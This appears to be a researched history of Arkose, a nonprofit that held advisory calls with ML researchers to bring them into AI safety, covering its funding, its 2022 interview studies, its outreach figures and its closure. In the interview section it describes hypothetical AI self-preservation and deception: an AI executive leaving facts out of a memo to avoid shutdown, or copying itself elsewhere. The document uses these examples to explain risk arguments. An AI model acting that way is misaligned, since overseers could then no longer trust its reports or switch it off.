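# Arkose: bringing experienced machine learning researchers into AI safety, 2023 to 2025

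## Arkose's history, from an interview project to closure in June 2025

Arkose was a small nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine learning researchers into AI safety. It served "mid-career ML professionals," a term it used loosely to include professors, postdocs, PhD students, and industry researchers and engineers. Its main service was a free one-on-one advisory call, which it held with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. It then closed because it could not raise more money, as its staff explained in a farewell post, *Arkose is Closing*.

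AI safety is research and policy work to prevent harm from AI systems. Arkose focused on technical research and on large-scale risks from advanced AI, but it did field-building rather than the research itself. *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, defines field-building as "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". In practice this means drawing people, money and institutions into the field.

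To find people to approach, Arkose looked mostly at three conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals, and these three are the most prestigious. Their reviewers reject most submissions, so Arkose took an accepted paper as a sign of a talented researcher. This filter is rough, because many papers have a long list of authors, some of them new PhD students.

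### From 97 interviews to the Field Building Hub

Arkose grew out of the work of Vael Gates, who uses the pronoun they. According to their Stanford staff profile, *Vael Gates*, Gates completed a PhD in neuroscience at UC Berkeley in 2021, focusing on computational models of how people collaborate. Gates then held a postdoctoral fellowship at two Stanford centres, one for international security and one for human-centred AI. In February and early March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, presenting the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI and asking, among other things, whether the researchers would be interested in working on the problem. The project also served as outreach. When Gates wrote to the interviewees about five months later, a minority reported that the conversation had led them to do something new in their work.

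On 28 July 2022 Gates launched a broader effort. In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022), they argued that newcomers to AI safety research could apply to many programmes for mentors, money and project ideas, while newcomers to field-building had no such programmes. The Hub would provide this support. Gates would hire contractors for particular projects at roughly $30 to $40 an hour, mentor them, and take on projects that other organisations suggested. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the Hub, with additional money from Stanford, the Long-Term Future Fund and two anonymous donors.

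FTX went bankrupt that November. Gates stopped hiring on the 12th, and the Hub spent its remaining weeks on work it had already begun. By the time Gates published their *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* in February 2023, the Hub had released 72 more interview transcripts, bringing the public total to 83 of 97. It had also built a website around the transcripts, with a statistical analysis and an interactive guide to common objections, and completed a pilot survey in which 28 researchers worked through about five hours of AI safety readings and questions.

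Gates acknowledged that two of the Hub's main aims had failed. The first was to carry out projects that the community suggested. Gates found that they rarely preferred other people's ideas to their own, and that they knew few people they would happily give a large project to. They matched one or two suggestions with someone ready to do the work. The second aim was to mentor people new to field-building. Gates found hiring, evaluating and training people stressful, and worked better with a few peers who already thought much like them. They also dropped several items on the original list, including a feature film about AI safety and help with field-building inside OpenAI and DeepMind. Gates did no proper impact assessment, which they put down to being "too lazy to do one or figure out how".

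Much of this was a matter of personal fit, and Gates planned the successor accordingly. It would have a smaller team, a narrower focus, no public call for projects and no mentoring programme. It would also have a new name, probably Arkose, so that another group could use the old, more ambitious one. At that point Gates leaned towards surveys, which can reach many researchers at once, over interviews, partly because Gates is an introvert and found interviews tiring. One-on-one conversations nevertheless became Arkose's central activity, and Gates conducted most of them for the first half-year.

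### One large grant, and calls from December 2023

The money came in mid-2023 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants to projects concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $683,000 for Arkose's general support. Players Philanthropy Fund was the receiving charity and acted as fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that accepts and administers donations for a project without charitable status of its own. In the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"), the recommenders on a panel each estimate how much good further money would do at each applicant, and they discuss and revise their estimates over several meetings. An algorithm allocates the funds by taking turns between recommenders, following each one's estimates. The funders, in this round Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute,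 decide how much weight each recommender gets and can adjust the final amounts. The process is designed to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes.

Because of that last feature, a large grant from this process shows that Arkose had at least one strong supporter among the six recommenders or the funders, but it is weaker evidence of how a typical funder would have rated the project. Arkose never found a second backer on the same scale.

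Arkose began holding calls in December 2023, inviting researchers by email and saying little in public. Gates later announced the service in Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*. The team then consisted of Gates, the founder, and Zach Thomas and Audra Zook, who worked in operations. The organisation is named after a rock. Gates compared the service with the one-on-one advice of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, but Arkose served mid-career people who wanted to enter technical AI safety and turned away applicants without machine learning experience.

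In early 2024, within about four months of Arkose's first calls, Gates tried to hire a second person to hold them, on a nine-month contract at a yearly rate of $75,000 to $95,000. In the advert, *AI Safety Call Specialist*, Arkose warned applicants that a larger AI safety organisation might absorb it or that Gates might go part-time, and that it had no funding yet for 2025.

No merger followed. Instead, Arkose announced on 1 August 2024 that Victoria Brook was taking over from Gates as executive director. Gates would stay on as president in an advisory role and become Head of Community at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and runs events. Brook writes on her website that she studied medicine and neuroscience at the University of Edinburgh. She had also worked for several small AI safety organisations, including AI Safety Quest and AI Safety Edinburgh. Her Arkose staff profile,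 *Victoria Brook*, also mentions research guides she had written and courses she had led.

Brook had already been holding the calls since late June. Gates and Brook held almost all of Arkose's first 223 calls. Arkose later credited Gates with 153 and Brook with 81, which adds up to 234, so perhaps they took some calls together.

That autumn Brook, now working from Edinburgh, advertised for an operations lead to start in December. Arkose's advertisement, *Operations Lead* (2024), offered an initial three-month contract because Arkose had yet to find funding for 2025 and beyond. Maris Sala took the role. Sala had helped set up ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety skills, and the London extension of SERI MATS, a mentorship programme for new researchers.

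### Why approach experienced researchers at all

The case for the calls was that AI safety needs researchers who can produce useful work soon, especially people who can lead projects. A professor or senior engineer already knows how to choose a problem, run experiments and publish, so has less to learn than a student. Yet Gates thought in 2022 that outreach to people at PhD level and above was neglected, and only 41% of their interviewees had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. If Gates was right, one good conversation might lead the right person to start work that they would otherwise begin years later, or never. Arkose sought out people with little previous exposure to AI safety because a call could make a larger difference with them than with people already moving into the field, who would probably get there without help.

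The step from conversation to changed work is the weakest. Gates had argued in 2022 that established researchers are less willing than college students to change careers "without a lot of infrastructure". Gates expected that AI research as a whole would first have to become more accepting of safety work, so that researchers could win prestige and promotion by doing it. Half of Gates's original plan was therefore to change the field's outlook, and the other half was to recruit individuals. Arkose worked mainly on recruitment. A call could supply some of the missing infrastructure by pointing people to grants, jobs and possible collaborators, but it could do little about what a researcher's department or employer rewards. When Arkose appealed for funds, it acknowledged that a mid-career change of research direction might be too much to ask of people who mostly got a single call and some follow-up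 by email.

Arkose also had to assume that AI safety was short of researchers rather than jobs and grants for them. Its staff admitted that many of the openings they recommended were already very competitive. They replied that the shortage might be of highly talented researchers specifically, which would favour outreach to senior people, and that academics can work on safety in the posts they already hold. The second reply is stronger, because a professor who redirects an existing group takes no one else's place. But it covers only part of Arkose's audience. An engineer in industry would usually have to win one of the scarce jobs, and Arkose noted that even academics would find the change hard without dedicated funding.

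Gates believed that clumsy outreach could do more damage among researchers than among students, and Arkose worried about making AI safety look junior or inexpert to experienced professionals. It therefore grew slowly and had someone who knew the technical literature lead every call. This protected quality, but it made Arkose depend on staff who were in high demand elsewhere.

### The last months

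Arkose asked the public for money twice through Manifund, a website where charitable projects can ask for donations. The first appeal is undated, but it gives a total of 223 calls, which places it between the operations advert of autumn 2024 (188 calls) and May 2025 (nearly 300). At a steady pace of calls, that would be around the turn of the year. Arkose expected the 2023 grant to last until May or June 2025. The only other grant it reported, from the previous twelve months, was a $10,000 "speculation grant" from the same source. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses these grants to answer urgent requests outside its twice-yearly rounds, and volunteers award them from small budgets.

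Running Arkose cost about $25,000 a month. The first appeal set a minimum of $75,000, enough to run for three months while looking for more funding, and put the cost of a full year at $300,000. Brook and Sala did not want to grow fast, and thought they could use at most $383,100 well in a year. They hoped to reach a wider audience. They had already tried approaching cybersecurity professionals, and thought some astrophysicists might adapt quickly because of their experience with machine learning and very large datasets. They left AI governance to organisations better placed to work on it.

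On 1 May 2025 Arkose warned publicly that it might have to close within weeks. Several funders had said that it fell just short of their funding bar, the expected benefit per dollar they require before making a grant. Arkose needed $200,000, two-thirds of a year's budget, which together with its remaining money would pay for another year. It welcomed small donors, but would ask them to pay only if their combined offers were enough to keep it going. Arkose changed the post's title after one reader took it to mean that closure was already settled. Another reader suggested Manifund, where donors get their money back if a project misses its minimum, and Arkose posted its second appeal there. After a third suggestion, it reposted the warning on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read.

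The second Manifund appeal did not come close to its minimum. The only public offer on its page was an $8,000 pledge, conditional on the total nearing that minimum, and Arkose later marked the appeal as no longer seeking funds. Arkose reported in its closing post that over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and to several minor ones, and had received little or no feedback. With little money left and few hints about what funders wanted, the team chose to close rather than redesign the programme in the hope of pleasing them. They remained enthusiastic about direct outreach to experienced researchers but cautioned about its risks, and Brook offered to talk to anyone planning a similar project.

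Arkose expected its lists of papers and opportunities and its database of researchers to stay online after it closed, with less frequent updates. A copy of Arkose's home page is now on Brook's personal web space, where her profile still describes her as executive director.

Gates later moved further from researcher outreach. FAR.AI's profile page, *Vael Gates*, lists them as its former Head of Content, responsible for the programme of the organisation's events. In January 2026 they founded Humans in Control, an American grassroots group that wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, succeeded them as executive director on 10 August 2026, and Gates stayed to support the group while looking for another role. In its announcement, Humans in Control (2026) named political will as the main bottleneck to AI safeguards,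 whereas Arkose had based its work on a shortage of researchers.

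## Preparing the approach: what interviews and a reading survey showed

Arkose's approach to researchers drew on two studies from 2022, before the organisation existed. The first, Gates's series of 97 interviews, showed which AI risk arguments researchers resisted and how often a single conversation had a lasting effect. In the second, a small survey, Gates and a colleague compared texts that an outreach group might send to researchers.

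### How the interviews worked

Gates recruited researchers by cold email and spoke to each on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's home page, 92 of the 97 came from a random selection of submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five had been recommended. Gates explained in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) that these were generally more senior people whose opinions on safety seemed especially useful. In *Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2022 talk at Stanford, Gates said the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid biasing the sample.

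Random invitations do not produce a random sample, because people decide whether to reply. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this point about a different survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspects that the people who answer are more junior. Gates's sample fits that pattern, since 38 of the 97 were PhD students and only 15 were professors of any rank. The results are therefore better evidence about early-career researchers than about the senior people who could redirect a whole research group.

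After some general questions about the benefits and risks of AI, Gates asked whether and when there would be AGI, meaning roughly AI that could do all current human jobs. They then presented two arguments and asked what the researcher thought of each.

The first argument, the alignment problem, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn such instructions into mathematics that a machine can optimise.

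The second, instrumental incentives, was that such a system will have reason to avoid being shut off or limited, whatever its goals. If the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans, people judge those plans from a one-page memo, and disapproval means a shutdown, the AI can do better by leaving information out of the memo. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. When the conversation allowed, Gates also asked whether the researcher would work on alignment.

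The Field Building Hub built a website around the interviews, called AI Risk Discussions. Sam Huang tagged the transcripts by theme and Maheen Shermohammed did the quantitative analysis, as Gates and several colleagues described in *“AI Risk Discussions” website*. The tagging was rough because Huang did most of it alone and not blind, and Gates did not check every tag. Anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it, even if they also rejected it.

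### What researchers accepted and what they objected to

Of the 97 interviewees, 73 (75%) said at some point that AGI would arrive eventually, and 21 (22%) said only that it never would. Of those 73 people, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, and 28% gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer. Nine interviewees said AGI would never come but also said when it might. Gates checked four of these transcripts, and in each the "never" came first, so these people may have changed their minds as they talked.

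The sceptics' most common reason was that they could not see AGI emerging from current progress. Others told Gates that human creativity or biology is special, that an intelligent machine would need a body, or that scientists must first understand the brain. Gates had these conversations before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and his own example of a capable system was GPT-3. An objection based on the pace of progress in early 2022 is now weak.

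The argument about the alignment problem persuaded 55 of the 95 people who responded to it, and the argument about instrumental incentives persuaded 55 of 91. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the alignment argument during their conversation. Gates often argued back, so the answers reflect people's reactions to a debate as well as their prior beliefs.

Many of those who rejected the alignment argument expected engineers to solve the problem in the ordinary course of building AI, or to catch failures in testing. Some thought designers would not write objectives that caused such trouble, or that perfect alignment was unnecessary. Others pointed out that humans are not aligned with each other either. Gates replied that most people have far less power than an advanced AI might, and that humans share a biology and much of their culture, whereas an AI's values could be much stranger.

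Researchers most often objected to the argument about instrumental incentives by saying that nobody would design a system's objective that way, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor it. Some said that people could switch the machine off. Gates answered that a system able to reason as well as a human would foresee this and could, for example, copy itself elsewhere, but conceded that no AI system in mid-2022 was doing anything like this. Some researchers thought it was too early to predict how future systems would fail. Gates sympathized, since someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s could have done little without knowing about deep learning, but this objection is strong only if AGI is far away.

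Seventeen people said they worried more about misuse of AI than about misaligned AI, and 11 said humanity faced other, more dangerous large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine partway through the interviews, and Gates thought this had influenced some answers.

The objections are useful for planning outreach because many amount to a belief that AI companies, governments or the normal process of engineering are already taking care of the problem. Shermohammed and Gates suggested telling researchers who believe this how small and poorly funded the safety field is compared with the effort to make AI more capable. They also thought that a fellow AI researcher with a strong technical background might be the best person to discuss AGI with sceptics.

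### Interest in doing the work

Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety in some form, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 people whose answers about working on alignment were recorded, 13 were potentially interested, which is 24% of that group and 13% of all 97 interviewees. The smaller figure is a better guide to what a cold approach might yield, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or the possibility of AGI, to avoid frustrating them. Gates also asked the question more often in the later interviews.

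Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined mostly said that they had other priorities and skills, that they wanted to see the problem in existing systems first, or that they were too far from the forefront of AI to contribute. Few wanted to change fields. One had already tried long-term safety work and found it depressing without a community to do it with.

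Gates came to think that many researchers had heard a narrower question than the one intended, namely whether they could fit a project like this into their existing work. Gates advised offering researchers concrete technical problems close to their current research and leaving the general philosophy aside. Taking up such a problem is a much smaller step than changing careers, but the caller has to know the safety literature well enough to find the overlap.

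### What people reported five to six months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask for permission to publish their transcripts. The other 11 had agreed to this before their interviews. Gates also asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. After a reminder, 82 people had replied.

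| Reported outcome | Number | Share of 82 who replied | Share of 86 contacted | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting effect on beliefs | 42 | 51% | 49% | 43% |
| New action at work | 12 | 15% | 14% | 12% |

The last column counts everyone who did not reply, or whom Gates did not ask, as unaffected, so it is a cautious minimum. Because the reply rate was high, the choice of denominator matters less than what people meant by "yes". They were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. Gates acknowledged that it was hard to know what the new actions were. A lasting effect on beliefs need not mean agreement, as it was more common among people who had never accepted the alignment argument (about 21 of 35) than among those who had (about 21 of 47).

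None of the 12 who took new action had said in the interview that they would work on alignment; they had either said no or given no answer. This could be due to chance. Eleven of the 13 interested people replied to the follow-up, and even if they were as likely to act as everyone else, there was about a one in six chance that none of them would. The two questions also measured different things. A researcher could decline to take up alignment research and still change a project or a decision, or express polite interest but have no suitable project to start. Either way, a researcher's enthusiasm during a call is poor evidence of what they will do afterwards.

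Almost none of the 12 had heard of AI alignment before. This fits Arkose's later preference for people with little previous exposure, but so few cases are only weak evidence.

### Who was receptive

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for ways to predict which researchers would respond well. Researchers who expected AGI were more likely to accept both arguments, as were those at higher-ranked universities. Those who accepted the arguments also had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. Age and whether someone worked in academia or industry made little difference.

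Many of these findings are weaker because they come from so many comparisons. Shermohammed correlated 12 measures of attitude or response with 31 personal characteristics, making 372 pairs, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would put about 19 pairs below the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and 17 fell below it. In a second version of the analysis, which classified research fields from Google Scholar and personal websites, 26 of 360 pairs fell below the threshold, with about 18 expected by chance. The link with university rank (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people, p = 0.002) is among the strongest, but it would also fail a strict correction. Gates planned to approach more people in reinforcement learning and statistical inference and fewer in computer vision, but warned that the data on subfields were "chaotic", and only nine interviewees with usable answers worked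 on inference.

A more reliable predictor was whether people said they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said yes, and they were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people, p = 0.0004). The correlation would remain significant after correcting for all 36 pairs among the study's nine main measures. Nobody who said no later reported a new action. Gates had avoided asking people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so 24 of 58 overstates how often people did. But the question is easy to ask at the end of a call. Neither people's AGI forecasts nor whether they accepted the arguments helped Gates predict lasting effects.

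### Which readings researchers liked

The reading survey was part of the Field Building Hub's pilot. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Collin Burns, 2022) describes the survey. Its 28 participants came from a random selection of authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2021. Each went through eight readings and talks in a fixed order and rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

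"More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, scored highest on the three ratings combined. Gates's Stanford talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman urging language researchers to engage with safety came next, followed by short pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell, both AI researchers. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research ranked sixth, Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard seventh, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI last. Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists tend to like these last three, and that they liked them too.

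Differences between adjacent entries in this ranking may mean little. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and one reader calculated that a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.29). The written comments are more informative. Participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical introductions and more lists of problems that a machine learning researcher could start on immediately.

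Several readers doubted that the ratings measured persuasion. On LessWrong, where Gates and Burns also posted the results, one pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. The reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy the posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that the field existed. Another said that an article unrelated to AI risk could have been rated highest. On the EA Forum, a reader worried that gentler material might lead people into topics that matter less for preventing catastrophe. Others suspected that the ratings reflected the authors' standing as much as their arguments. Gates agreed that standing seemed important but did not expect to have the resources to test it by swapping the authors' names.

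A more basic criticism was that the study assumed the arguments were right and treated disagreement as a problem of framing. Gates referred this critic to the interviews, which do record researchers' reasons, and added that AI researchers may have different goals from effective altruists and could rationally continue their research even if the risk were high. Pointing to the interviews is a fair reply, but the point about goals does not address the interviewees who thought the arguments were wrong. An organisation that chooses texts by how well researchers receive them needs another way to find out when researchers who disagree are right.

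The survey also suggested that outreach could do harm. In their retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub, Gates judged that 8 of the 28 participants ended up fairly or highly interested in alignment and that 2 were "actively aggravated". Gates wanted a better ratio of interested to aggravated participants before expanding.

### Why conversation looked better than text

Lukas Trötzmüller turned the interviews into an interactive guide to try to reach many people at once. Readers see an argument and indicate whether they agree. They can then pick from a list of possible objections and read a counterargument. In *AI Safety Arguments*, Trötzmüller and Gates (2023) doubted that this could replace talking to someone. Readers can choose only from the listed objections, and then face a long text trying to refute them, which might harden their resistance.

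Gates thought established researchers, who have more settled views than students, need a real exchange before they change their minds. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compared the work to therapy, where the relationship affects how open a person is regardless of how strong the arguments are. They credited their own results partly to being friendly, knowing the arguments and having a Stanford position. This is a plausible case for one-on-one calls, but neither study compared a call with reading a text or with no contact.

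A newer survey suggests that callers should still not expect researchers to bring up extinction themselves. In about October 2025, Ananya Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported on a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 answers analysed, 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 9.9% for other misuse. The survey asked only for each person's greatest worry, so it does not show how many took existential risk seriously. In a 2016 survey that Gates cited in their talk, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Someone could believe that and still worry most about misuse. Shermohammed and Gates had advised outreach workers to explain clearly how risks from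 advanced AI differ from misuse, and the newer answers make that advice more relevant.

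## Reaching researchers: the emails, the calls and the follow-up

Most of Arkose's calls began with an unsolicited email. Staff built a database of people with accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. In late 2023 they ranked these people by how likely they seemed to be interested in AI safety, and emailed the most promising first. Arkose wrote in its closing post that it chose the authors "most likely to benefit from a call", but did not explain how it judged this.

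### Emails and response rates

Arkose invited 200 to 500 people a week, and its overall response rate was 2.3%. The emails were almost generic. Arkose adjusted them for broad differences, such as whether someone worked in academia or industry, and left any real tailoring for the call.

A low response rate is normal for this audience. Gates's recruitment email for the 2022 interviews looked like an ordinary academic request and offered payment, but Gates recalled that the response rate was usually below 5%. Arkose was offering free advice, so a somewhat lower rate is unsurprising.

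Arkose's published figures are hard to reconcile. Of its 311 calls, 179 came from emails to conference authors. At a 2.3% response rate, that would take about 7,800 emails (179 ÷ 0.023) if every response became a call. At 200 to 500 emails a week, Arkose could have sent that many in 16 to 39 weeks, but it held calls for about 78 weeks. If it had kept up that weekly volume throughout, it would have invited between 15,600 and 39,000 people and received roughly 360 to 900 responses, two to five times the 179 calls.

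Arkose did not define a "response", and many people may have replied only to decline, or booked a call and missed it. The weekly volume may describe only the busier months, and it is unclear how Arkose counted reminders. A reasonable planning range for similar outreach is about 45 to 220 emails per call.

The response rate also fell, from 2.9% under Gates to 1.7% after Brook took over. In its first funding appeal, Arkose gave two reasons for the fall. It had written to the most promising researchers first and was now contacting people it was less sure about. Brook was also in Britain, while Gates had worked on Pacific time, so researchers in the United States could now book only morning calls.

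The time-zone explanation suggests that Arkose used "response" to mean a booking, because awkward hours would discourage people from booking but would hardly stop them from writing back to decline. If so, the estimate of 7,800 emails is roughly right, and Arkose cannot have invited hundreds of people every week.

Both changes came at about the same time, so comparing the two rates does not reveal which mattered more. The weaker leads are the more worrying explanation for anyone copying the model, because a project can hire a caller in America, as Arkose hoped to do, but the best names on any ranked list run out. Arkose was looking for new leads and revising its emails, and pointed out that the number of experienced researchers grows every year.

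Outreach seems to have supplied a smaller share of the later calls. It accounted for 66% of the first 223 calls, or about 147. The final count of calls from outreach was 179, which leaves about 32 of the last 88. The real decline may be smaller, because the final count covers only authors from the three conferences and would leave out any calls that came from Arkose's emails to cybersecurity professionals.

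### Who the participants were

The remaining participants applied through Arkose's website or were referred, including by 80,000 Hours and the MATS mentorship programme. They generally knew more about AI safety than those reached by email. In replies to questions on Manifund, Arkose estimated that 46% of the people it reached by email had no prior knowledge of the subject. Another 25% were "sympathetic", meaning they had heard vague arguments but were largely unfamiliar with the field. These estimates were based on the caller's judgement after each call.

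Arkose tried to get more referrals but concluded that much of its counterfactual effect came from direct outreach. It chose to contact researchers directly even though referred participants were easier to find and needed less introduction. It also considered other ways to reach newcomers, such as a stall at a machine learning conference or advertising through university computer science departments.

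Arkose did not track participants' locations closely. It had location data for 56% of its calls, mostly those from direct outreach. Of these, 90% were with people in the United States, the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe. The other 17 calls included some with researchers in China, Korea and Singapore.

### What happened on a call

Arkose advertised calls of about half an hour. They averaged 37 minutes, ranging from 10 to 79. The caller introduced catastrophic and existential risks from AI, discussed research directions related to the participant's expertise, and suggested suitable jobs, grants or training. If the participant already had a plan for getting into AI safety, the caller gave feedback on it. The caller could also offer to introduce the participant to an expert.

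With people who had come through a cold email, Brook spent more time on why anyone might worry about large-scale risks before turning to technical work. Referred participants needed less of this and benefited mainly from the caller's knowledge of what AI safety organisations were looking for, and therefore which next steps were realistic.

For a newcomer, this was a lot to absorb in 37 minutes. Even so, 96% of Arkose's participants had only one call, and Arkose offered a second only occasionally. It wanted to speak to many people while giving each a professional and fairly thorough introduction, and thought a single good call balanced these aims best.

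That policy suits people who need only a pointer, but someone who leaves a first call interested and undecided may need a second conversation. Brad Knox, a computer science professor, credited "a few calls and emails" with giving him an overview of the field in a testimonial on Arkose's home page, but he had already noticed how close his research was to AI alignment. Several of the other testimonials also came from people who were planning to move into safety or already working on it, so they are poor evidence of how a typical cold contact experienced the call.

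### The pitch

A commenter on Manifund asked how Arkose appealed to people who already had stable jobs and might not want career coaching. Arkose agreed that coaching was often the wrong pitch, especially for academics. Brook varied the pitch a lot, but often stressed that AI safety could do good and was a legitimate research field, where researchers could publish at top conferences and get funding.

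Brook then looked for technical overlap with the person's own research, and usually found some because AI safety had become so broad. Conversations with professors often turned to grants that were open at the time. This approach matches Gates's advice after the 2022 interviews to start from a researcher's existing work. However, a pitch built on overlap and funding makes it easy for a professor to relabel existing research as safety work to win a grant, unless the caller explains which problems matter and why.

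### What the caller had to know

Arkose described the caller's job in its 2024 advert, *AI Safety Call Specialist*. The specialist would hold several calls a day and handle the follow-up for each, including introductions and unusual requests. Applicants did not have to be experts, but ideally they could skim a research paper's abstract and explain its main ideas to a technical professional. Before an interview, they were to learn their way around Arkose's list of opportunities. They also needed a rough overview of safety research. For example, Arkose hoped they could say in one sentence what scalable oversight is (supervising AI systems on tasks where experts cannot easily check the results) and why it matters.

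Applicants to Arkose did tasks that resembled the job. They drafted what they would say to an imaginary professional and practised a call with Gates playing the researcher. Successful candidates would then do a two-day paid trial, and might speak to a real AI professional in the later stages. Arkose also looked for people who could explore other points of view and still argue for their own, a useful skill with researchers who often have serious objections.

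Arkose later estimated that it could hold up to about 450 calls a year if Brook handed off enough other work, or 800 with a dedicated specialist. Finding enough leads for 800 calls would have been difficult. If 60% of them came from outreach at the 1.7% response rate, Arkose would have had to send about 28,000 emails a year, even if every response became a call. That is about 540 a week, more than the top of its reported range.

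### Goals, check-ins and introductions

During the call, participants could set goals for their next steps, and Arkose would later check in with them. Of the 311 participants, 114 (37%) set goals. Arkose did not report how many met them. When Arkose launched the service publicly in February 2024, it also offered six months of support as needed, such as talking through new options or pointing out new resources. Most of this support was by email, which took far less of the caller's time than a second call.

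Arkose relied on a panel of AI safety experts for technical depth and matched participants with them by research interests and career stage. The panel had grown to 41 experts by the time Arkose closed. An expert could explain the literature in more detail or discuss a particular project, so the caller needed only a broad knowledge of the field.

Arkose asked participants about these introductions six weeks after making them. Of the 14 who gave feedback, 9 had spoken with the expert. Of those 9, 6 called the connection "valuable" and 3 "extremely valuable". Nine experts who had spoken with a participant also gave feedback, and seven were positive. Arkose did not report how many introductions it made. People who ignored an introduction were probably also more likely to ignore the survey, so the share of introductions that led to a conversation may be lower than 9 in 14.

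### The papers, opportunities and database

Arkose's website supported the calls and was open to everyone. Gates had written in the retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub that the available material didn't tell researchers from a particular subfield which current papers to read if they wanted to start an alignment project. Arkose tried to fill this gap with *AI Safety Papers*, a collection of about 20 papers it chose with help from its expert panel.

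After some overviews of the risks, Arkose grouped the papers by technical problem:

- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- interpretability, or working out how a model arrives at its outputs
- robustness to attacks and unfamiliar conditions
- scalable oversight
- deception by AI systems, including how to detect it and limit the damage

A few sentences in each group explain why the problem matters. Arkose also kept a longer list that readers could filter by topic. Its *Glossary* defines 14 topics, including reinforcement learning, computer security and mathematical theory, so researchers could start with methods they already knew. Introductory courses appear only near the end of the shorter page, with blog posts and newsletters. The posts include Steinhardt's series and Bowman's essay, which both did well in the 2022 reading survey.

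Arkose's opportunities page was also aimed at people with established careers. Professors could find research grants, computing resources and money for developing a course, and engineers could find safety teams that were hiring. Arkose noted that a fellowship at RAND, an American policy research organisation, was open to machine learning engineers as well as policy specialists. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, offered experienced people year-long residencies paying $100,000 to $300,000. It also offered them unpaid visits of three to six months, which might suit an academic on sabbatical.

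One of the largest entries was *A Call for AI Safety Research*, in which Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, invited technical research proposals. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and encouraged applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the topics. A professor who had just heard the case for safety research could apply for funding for a first project.

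Arkose adapted its database of researchers from one that Sören Mindermann, an AI safety researcher, no longer maintained. Visitors could filter it by institution and role, and use it to find collaborators or professors who were hiring postdocs or PhD students. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* is for people at an earlier stage, who are choosing where to do a doctorate.

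Arkose also sent a regular newsletter listing new jobs, grants and computing resources. This kept it in touch with people who were not ready to act when they had their call. The newsletter was not among the resources Arkose expected to keep available after closing.

### How the resources have aged

The grant listings went out of date fastest. When Arkose last updated its *Opportunities* page, on 27 May 2025, several deadlines had already passed, including Open Philanthropy's on 15 April. The other fixed deadlines have since passed too, and Open Philanthropy has changed its name to Coefficient Giving (UC Santa Cruz, *Open call*, 2026).

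The page also omits newer sources of funding. One is the Alignment Project, which launched on 30 July 2025 and offers researchers up to £1 million each, and sometimes more, according to its listing on the British government's grants website. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the fund's backers, reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

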